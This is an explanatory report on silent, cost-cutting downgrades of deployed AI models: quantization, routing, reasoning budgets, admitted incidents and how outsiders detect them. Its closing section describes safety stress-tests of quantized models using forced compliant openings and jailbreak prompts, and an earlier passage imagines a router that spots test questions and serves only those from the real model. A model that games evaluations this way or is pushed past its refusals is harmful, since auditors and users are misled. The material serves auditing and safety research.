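# Silent downgrades in deployed AI models: how to detect them and what they do to safety guarantees

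## What is a silent downgrade, and what do providers change to save money?

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model, and the provider sends text back. The provider may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a hosting company that runs models released by other firms. Either way, the user sees only the model's name and its answers. The provider controls the system that produces those answers and can change it at any time.

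A silent downgrade is an unannounced change that cuts the cost of serving a model and may lower its quality, whatever the provider intended. The main kinds are quantization (storing the model's numbers with less precision), routing some requests to a cheaper model, and shortening the reasoning a model does before it answers. Silent downgrades are a type of silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define as a change that materially affects what users see "without corresponding public disclosure", whether it improves the model or makes it worse. They worry that developers publish safety tests of one system while users may be talking to another.

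Some changes resemble silent downgrades but fall outside the definition. One kind is a downgrade that the provider announces. In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety report that came with the GPT-5 model, stated that a "mini version" would take over once a user reached a usage limit. This saves money, but OpenAI disclosed it. Another kind is a bug that doesn't save the provider money. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* reported the repair of a fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. Nothing in the entry suggests that the fault saved money. However, accidental damage to answers does count if it results from a provider quietly installing cheaper software, because the definition doesn't require intent.

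Providers also make some changes for safety. A provider might tighten the filter that blocks dangerous requests without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers. Abraham and Bucknall would call this a silent update even if the model itself stayed the same. It is a downgrade in the sense used here only if it also cuts costs. For example, a provider could send sensitive conversations to a model that is both more cautious and cheaper, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether safety or savings was the main reason.

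### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a contract. The application first adds the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, and descriptions of tools such as web search to the question. Processing this text costs money, so a provider can save by dropping old parts of the conversation. Filters check the request, and a router may then choose which model will answer. A reasoning setting controls how much that model reasons before answering.

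Next, the provider assigns the request to a machine. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes routing requests around the world based on geography, free capacity and chip type, then choosing a machine based on its load and whether it still holds earlier work on the same text. The machine processes the request in a batch with other users' requests. Batching saves money because the machine has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, only once for the whole batch.

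The model processes the entire input in one compute-heavy pass. It then generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the weights. Reasoning tokens generally come before the visible answer. The cost of each pass depends partly on the numerical precision of the weights and of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier text.

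The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user, including the precision and the hardware. Abraham and Bucknall classify quantization as a change to the model, and changes to routing and reasoning budgets as changes to the system around it. They add a third layer for differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface other firms' programs use to call the model. They argue that current governance rules focus mostly on the model, while many of the changes happen in the system.

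### Quantization

Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the number of possible patterns from 65,536 to 16. If the 16 patterns stand for levels spread evenly between -1 and 1, the levels are about 0.133 apart, and the first three above zero are 0.067, 0.20 and 0.33. Weights of 0.15 and 0.23 both round to 0.20, so the difference between them is lost. Rounding moves no weight by more than half a step, and many of the errors cancel when the model adds up thousands of products, but some don't. Practical schemes reduce the damage by giving each small block of weights its own range, so that the levels fall close to the actual weights.

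A model with 70 billion parameters (weights) needs about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits, since each weight takes two bytes. At 4 bits it needs about 35 GB, plus a little for the block ranges, so it fits on a chip with 80 GB of memory, which the 16-bit version does not. The 4-bit version can also run faster, because the machine has about a quarter as much data to read for every token.

It is harder to state how much rounding harms a model. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of reporting an average, such as a drop in benchmark accuracy. The study looked for tokens that a quantized model can no longer produce as its top choice for any input, because some other token always scores higher after rounding. In a small model from the Chinese Qwen family, the lost tokens were overwhelmingly Korean, Chinese, Thai, Arabic and Hebrew, so an English benchmark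 would miss the loss. However, the study covered only three models, all tiny by commercial standards, and used the simplest kind of rounding, so its results don't measure what large providers serve.

Researchers differ on how harshly to judge a provider who quantizes without mentioning it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) ranks this as the least adversarial of five kinds of provider behaviour and notes that it need not involve malice, while *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it "the cost-relevant same-weights cheat". Providers rarely disclose the precision they use. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of individual models. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq served the same weights without stating the precision, so a customer comparing the two companies' prices cannot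 know whether the products are the same.

### The KV cache

Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the text it has processed. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers in every layer, a key and a value. When it works on the next token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. Recomputing these lists for the whole text at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the machine stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the conversation.

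If a model has 80 layers and each stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token, or about a third of a megabyte at 16 bits. One user's conversation of 100,000 tokens then fills about 33 GB, nearly as much as the 70-billion-parameter model itself at 4 bits. Storing the cache at 4 bits reduces it to about 8 GB. A provider can also delete entries for tokens that seem unimportant.

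Both measures store the model's record of the conversation (the cache) less precisely or drop parts of it, without changing the weights. Short test questions are a poor way to detect either measure because they barely fill the cache.

### Routers and reasoning effort

A router saves money by sending easy requests to cheaper models. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models manually.

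List prices suggest how much a silent downgrade can save. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and one-twentieth as much for GPT-6 Luna. If a reseller charged customers for Sol but secretly sent 30% of the work to Luna, its bill would fall by 28.5% (the diverted share multiplied by one minus the price ratio, or 0.30 × 0.95). *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, calls this partial substitution and notes that it cannot be detected from any single response. In the worst case that *Ventor-QTest* considers, the provider's router recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the real model.

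A router doesn't necessarily make answers worse if the provider discloses it. A small model answers many questions as well as a large one, and the harm comes from requests that the router wrongly sends to the small model.

Providers can also save money without changing a model's weights by lowering its default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's guide for developers lists levels from "none" to "max", and the supported levels vary by model. Depending on the problem, a model may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At $10 per million tokens, 500 cost half a cent and 20,000 cost 20 cents, so lowering the default by one level can save a good deal.

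Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counted 72 possible configurations of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 by combining two products, three model sizes, six effort levels and two speeds. He noted that Luna at extra-high effort may be both better and cheaper than Sol at medium effort, so a cheaper configuration isn't necessarily worse.

API customers have some protection because they can set the reasoning effort themselves. OpenAI also tells them how many reasoning tokens they used, because it bills for them, though it doesn't show the text. A single low count is weak evidence of a downgrade, since the models adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

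### Snapshots and aliases

Providers let customers call a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, or an alias, which is a stable name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page lists the alias gpt-5.4-mini beside the snapshot gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17. Software that calls an alias gets whichever snapshot it points to that day. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest in May 2026 and moved it to a new snapshot in June, August and October. It announced each move, but the announcements do not describe how the model's behaviour changed.

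The Chinese developer DeepSeek released ten documented versions under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. All nine developers in their sample offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently stood for. None of the seven with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot it was running.

Model names can mislead because an alias and a snapshot can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers between the two. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing identifier, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The promise seems to rule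 out substituting a quantized copy, since its weights would be different. It is less clear whether the promise covers the precision of the KV cache, which the page doesn't mention.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Someone who sends the same question twice and gets a worse answer the second time may suspect a downgrade. Usually there is a duller explanation. At each step a model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Developers can often switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. (GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures, so its customers lack even that option.)

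A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the variation to batching. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

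Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. At a common 16-bit precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. At 32 bits the variation disappeared. In one example, the model put "know" ahead of "have" by six points in one run, but put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a point in another. A long chain of reasoning contains many such near-ties, and one different token can change everything after it. The same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point on a larger mathematics test, so the 9-point figure partly reflects how few questions the first test has.

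A provider could remove the variation caused by batching. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. But the software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Few providers have much reason to accept that slowdown, and as long as they don't, a modest downgrade can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in answers.

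### Why providers cut costs, and which savings do no harm

Chips are scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, and OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world". Demand also has peaks, while the number of chips stays the same from hour to hour. A provider that runs short can reject requests, charge more for speed, or limit usage. OpenAI's API has an error code for an overloaded server, and TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that ChatGPT Plus users were quickly using up their new limits. Customers notice and complain about all of these measures, but they may never notice if the provider relieves the shortage by serving a slightly worse model.

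Flat-rate subscriptions give providers a stronger incentive to cut computation. An API customer pays for each reasoning token, but a subscriber's extra tokens bring in no revenue, so the provider saves money by trimming them. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that the use a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices. This gap illustrates the incentive, but it doesn't measure OpenAI's losses, because API prices include a margin and few subscribers can be using close to the maximum. The incentive doesn't prove that any provider has acted on it, and the incidents that providers have admitted are a separate matter.

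Providers can also save money without making the product worse. OpenAI's July 2026 account of GPT-5.6 mostly describes savings that should not affect answers. Better load balancing keeps chips from sitting idle. Prompt caching reuses the stored keys and values when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite its kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, and says this and related kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

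Speculative decoding adds a smaller model, but in its standard form it is not a downgrade. The small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. The main model keeps the tokens that pass and replaces the first that fails. The checking rule preserves the main model's probabilities exactly, so a bad draft wastes time without changing the quality of the answer. OpenAI reports that improving its draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

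Customers saw some benefit when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% the day after the post appeared. But a mistake in a faster kernel can damage answers just as coarse rounding can. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in tools for checking kernels and that it aims to serve more tokens "while preserving the intelligence" that users expect. The post gives figures for the savings from the kernels and the draft model, but no before-and-after measurements of quality for either.

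## What downgrades have providers admitted, and what is only suspected?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that their models at times gave worse answers than they should have. In the accounts described below, they attribute this mostly to bugs, and also to a few deliberate changes meant to make a product faster or less wordy. Some of those changes are silent downgrades or close to it, since the definition doesn't depend on intent. Neither company admits in these accounts to secretly making a model worse to save money. Users suspect much more than the companies have admitted, but they haven't proved it so far.

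Anthropic has given the most detail, about faults in its servers in 2025 and in Claude Code, its programming tool, in 2026.

| What went wrong | Began | Fixed | Days | Anthropic's explanation to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept 2025 | 30 | Postmortem, 17 Sept 2025 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept 2025 | 8 | Postmortem, 17 Sept 2025 |
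| Faulty selection of the next token | 26 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept (Haiku 3.5), 12 Sept (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 | Postmortem, 17 Sept 2025 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 34 | Notice in the product at the time |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 | Postmortem, 23 Apr 2026 |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4 | Postmortem, 23 Apr 2026 |

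### Anthropic's bugs of 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to complain about its answers. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it did not open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The longest-lasting of these problems was a routing error. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming feature that would let Claude Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, its system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads work across machines (load balancing) made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

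The problem affected some users much more than others. Routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too, while other people noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Customers who bought the same model through Amazon's cloud service were affected much less, with the error peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

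On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.

The token-selection bug was in the step that narrows Claude's choice of next token to the most probable candidates. Doing this exactly across many chips was slow, so Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only about very unlikely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. They blamed mismatched precision (some steps ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens first) and added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding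 a worse bug. At certain batch sizes, the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Nothing suggests that the routing error saved money, so it wasn't a silent downgrade. The token-selection bug comes closer to being one, since the damage came from software that Anthropic had chosen for its speed. But the change that triggered the bug was meant to make the results more accurate.

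Users first heard about these problems through short notices. On 9 September the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's status page, which admitted that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for almost a month. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list on 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its log of a follow-up incident. The full explanation came on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug.

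Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing. The company denied that it ever lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", but to outsiders, an intermittent fault that affected only some users would have looked a lot like rationing.

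### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic began investigating a new wave of complaints in early March 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested Claude through it during those weeks would have missed the problems Claude Code users were having.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to "high". Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, "medium" effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so on 4 March Anthropic made it the default. A dialog box in the product explained why, so this downgrade was not silent. When users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added startup notices and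 a more visible effort selector, but most people left the setting on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

The loss of earlier reasoning came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's past reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Prompt caching avoids reprocessing this text, but the cached copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the next message then takes much more computation. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug made the program delete it on every later turn. Claude kept working as it lost the record of why it had done things, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also kept changing the text, which defeated the cache and probably increased computation overall.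 Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

Some customers routinely return to sessions left idle for an hour, which Anthropic described as a "corner case". Willison (2026) had eleven such sessions open when the postmortem appeared and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Human and automated code review and several kinds of testing failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for staff to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

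The limit on length is the clearest silent downgrade of the three. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Shorter answers also cost less to produce. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no harm, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers deleted lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. That figure doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code became overall.

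At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems users reported. Many staff were not using the exact version that customers had. Each change also affected a different group of users at a different time, so together the changes looked like a vague, general decline.

Anthropic wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models." This is easier to defend for the models than for the product. The company made medium effort the default knowing that its tests showed slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It could reply that the model was the same, that waiting time is part of quality, and that anyone could switch back. But customers using the default still got worse answers on some tasks because of a deliberate decision.

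Some users doubted the stated motive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic's account mentions both delay and the cost to users of resuming, so the two explanations are similar. Outsiders can't establish how much Anthropic's own costs influenced the decision. InfoQ also reported complaints that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that they can see this only by turning on detailed logs. The postmortem didn't cover this issue.

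### What OpenAI found in Codex

OpenAI had a similar episode with Codex, its programming tool, but reached a less clear conclusion. Complaints grew around the launch of the model gpt-5-codex in September 2025, although the company's usage figures showed nothing wrong. OpenAI assigned engineers to spend a week proposing possible causes and testing them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

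OpenAI did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse on evaluations, and a statistical model of which users came back from hour to hour gave some support to this finding, so OpenAI removed those machines. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose had made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also examined "compaction", which happens when a conversation nearly fills the space available. Codex has the model write a summary, deletes the conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that results got worse as the number of compactions in a session rose, and users were compacting more often than before.

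The team also ruled out other suspected causes. The text that describes the available tools to the model had accidentally included two extra newline characters, but the team concluded that they made no difference. Web search and two months of prompt changes had not caused a decline either.

*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a post by Editor J on an anonymous website, reports that OpenAI had a briefer problem in May 2026. According to the post, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, acknowledged on 15 May that GPT-5.5 had worked worse there for two days because of a pair of bugs, and announced a fix the next day. The sourcing is thin, and the post's account of the bugs gives no reason to think they saved OpenAI money.

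### Suspicions about GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 users reported that a hidden setting governing how much GPT-5.6 Sol reasons had temporarily fallen from 960 to 128. If OpenAI made that change without announcing it, it would be a clear example of a silent downgrade. But both the figures and the inference that OpenAI was saving computation come from users. The setting may also be only a ceiling or a rough guide, and many questions need little reasoning at either level. So even if the figures are right, we can't conclude from them that the model reasoned 7.5 times less, or that its answers were 7.5 times worse.

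OpenAI's public statements that month were about demand. On 14 July, eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026) reported that early interest in GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded the company's expectations. OpenAI responded by temporarily lifting the five-hour usage limit for eligible subscribers and resetting their quotas. This could equally mean that its chips were under pressure or that it had capacity to spare. In its July account of engineering savings, OpenAI also described using GPT-5.6 Sol to find better batching and cache settings for each kind of work.

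Codex users made a complaint that others can check, unlike a general feeling that the model has become stupid. They said that in mid-July OpenAI had cut the amount of text GPT-5.6 Sol could hold at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, and on 21 July one of them filed a public request to restore it. A smaller limit forces Codex to compact long conversations more often, which OpenAI's own tests the year before had linked to worse results.

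OpenAI announces some changes to its models. Its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, introduced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and stated that Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version. One name therefore covered two models, but readers of the card could tell which product used which.

On 15 September, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) that praise for GPT-6 Astra had turned within days into complaints about *jiangzhi*, or "lowered intelligence". Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was routing them to weaker models. The article attributes the problem to a shortage of computing power. According to its headline, OpenAI has begun to fix the problem, but the evidence for this is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, which some users felt had helped. The article quotes no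 confirmation from OpenAI that it rerouted users.

快科技 recommended a web page meant to identify the model behind the answers. The user gives Astra three random challenges and pastes the replies into the page, which relies on each language model's tendency to favour certain numbers when asked to pick one at random. The idea is reasonable, but the Astra complaints remain a suspicion because the article gives no error rate for the page, and people who already suspect a downgrade are the most likely to try it.

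### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

ChatGPT users had made the same accusation three years earlier, in spring 2023, when many became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Some believed that OpenAI had degraded it to save computation, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions, at a temperature of 0.1 to keep random variation low.

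Their best-known test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, and it answered "not prime" for almost every number, which is correct half the time when half the numbers are prime. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

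The study's first version had used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% on this test, and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "composite". They argued that GPT-4's usual answer had changed without any loss of skill. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in months of expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers frequently and cheaply adjust by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

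The figures above come from the revised study, which added 500 composites and still showed a large fall. The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose only numbers with no factor below 30, to rule out easy answers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could often spot this when it worked through the steps. The June version had stopped doing this useful check, even if it could still have done it with a different prompt.

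The programming test supports the objection more clearly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. In June it also answered 5% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, down from 21% in March.

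Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that put the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month, found mostly small shifts on common benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues put at below 5%. Because OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June snapshots, comparing them could not reveal a secret change within either one. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not alleging deliberate degradation.

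However, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in a model's behaviour can cause problems for customers even if its capability is unchanged. A program written to accept only plain code breaks when the model adds formatting marks around the code.

### How much complaints prove

Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was declining and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws "now that the novelty has worn off". People also give a model harder work as they come to trust it. OpenAI's Codex team found some sign of this. Sessions had stayed about the same length, but users were connecting more outside tools to them, and the team's evaluations favoured simple setups. Memory is also selective. A user who compares a brilliant answer from launch week with a recent mistake is comparing two unusual cases, and most people keep no record of the ordinary ones.

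Chance alone will produce plenty of sincere complaints that a model has got worse. Suppose that a model fails on 10% of tasks and never changes, and that a million people each give it 20 tasks a day. Each day about 43,000 of them will see it fail at least five times, more than double its usual rate. If a few hundred of those people posted about it, the problem would look widespread, because people who had a normal day have no reason to post.

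Complaints appear whether or not a provider has changed anything. 快科技 remarked that they follow every major release within days. Complaints alone are therefore weak evidence of a downgrade, and even weaker evidence of the motive for one.

Users' complaints still deserve attention. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users were right that something had gone wrong while the company's own tests showed nothing. Willison, who had been sceptical in 2023, wrote in April 2026 that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". But users couldn't identify the cause, because a caching bug, a terse system prompt and deliberate rationing look much the same to the person receiving the answers.

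Complaints are more convincing when they come with records. During the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first to editing it straight away, and that it was reasoning less deeply. InfoQ noted that Anthropic didn't verify all her claims in its postmortem, but that the symptoms closely matched the causes it found. Logs like these avoid the problem of selective memory, but the work they record may also have changed over time.

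Anthropic said that users who sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. Only the provider can do this, so outsiders have to compare many answers using statistical tests.

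## Does a model's safety training survive quantization?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. They usually test the trained model at full precision, which is 16 bits for most models. If a provider then stores the weights or the KV cache with fewer bits, users talk to a version that may never have been through those tests.

In the experiments so far, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits has rarely changed how often it refuses. At 4 bits, some models refuse less, some refuse more, and many hardly change. The number of bits poorly predicts which will happen, and the checks engineers normally run on a compressed model can miss a change in refusals.

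Researchers measure the change in refusals in two ways, which can give very different results. The flip rate is the share of prompts refused by the original model that the changed model answers. The net shift is the change in the overall refusal rate, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 prompts, and its compressed version answers 20 of those 100 but refuses 20 that the original answered. The flip rate is 20% and the net shift is zero.

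### Three small models at 4 bits

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports the best-controlled of these experiments, which compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their own 4-bit copies on a single Apple computer. Both versions got the same prompts and always output the most probable next token. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data, which left less room to pick flattering results afterwards.

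The first test used 562 harmful requests. Kaya took the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from a copy of the model altered not to refuse, and had each version continue from there. Safety training acts mostly on the opening words of a reply, so a weakened refusal should be easiest to see in this test. The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's training, and let the model start its own reply.

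| Model | Forced start, automated judge | Forced start, human labels | Jailbreak prompts, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

The table shows the net shift at 4 bits in percentage points, where a positive number means the model complied more often. Only the shifts for Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start and for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts were statistically significant.

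With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases at 4 bits, up from 18.0%, according to the judge. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand (400 pairs across the three models), without knowing which version had written them, and found a much larger shift. The two results differ mainly because of replies that hit the 128-token limit. Many of these opened with something like a refusal, began to comply, and were cut off at about that point. Kaya counted them as harmful, while the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. Kaya's estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33 points, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

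Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after quantization (34.8% at 4 bits, down from 45.0% at full precision). But the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%). It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts written in that style, rather than better at recognizing harm.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On the 200 jailbreak prompts that Kaya used while designing the study, its 4-bit copy appeared 10 points more compliant than the original. On fresh prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor who used only the first 200 prompts would have reported a serious loss of safety.

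Kaya also ran an 8-bit copy of each model as a control. Rounding to 8 bits barely affects how well these models predict text, yet in the forced-start test it changed the judge's verdict on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts for the three models. The overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points. The verdicts probably changed because of near-ties between tokens, which also make ordinary answers vary. A list of prompts on which only the compressed model misbehaved is weak evidence that compression weakened its safety training, because a harmless change would produce such a list too.

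### The particular rounding error matters

Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly. Perhaps any change of that size would have caused the same shifts, in which case they would reflect a weakness of the model and have little to do with quantization. To test this, Kaya added fake rounding errors to the original weights. Three versions used the real errors, shuffled within small blocks of weights, and three used random noise of the same overall size.

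On average, the six random versions raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers by 0.4 points, while the real rounding raised it by 6.2. The random versions cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by an average of 1.1 points, while the real rounding cut it by 10.3. When Kaya reversed the sign of every error (W − E), the estimated effects also reversed. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers fell by 3.0 points and Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rose by 3.7, though neither change is significant by itself. Scaling the real error changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Half the error cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points, and twice the error cut it by 17.8.

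So the pattern of the errors determines the direction of the shift, and for a given pattern, larger errors produce a larger shift. However, individual random versions also caused shifts, which for Llama-3.2-3B ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points but averaged near zero. Six draws is also a small sample, and the three shuffled versions alone averaged almost half the real shift.

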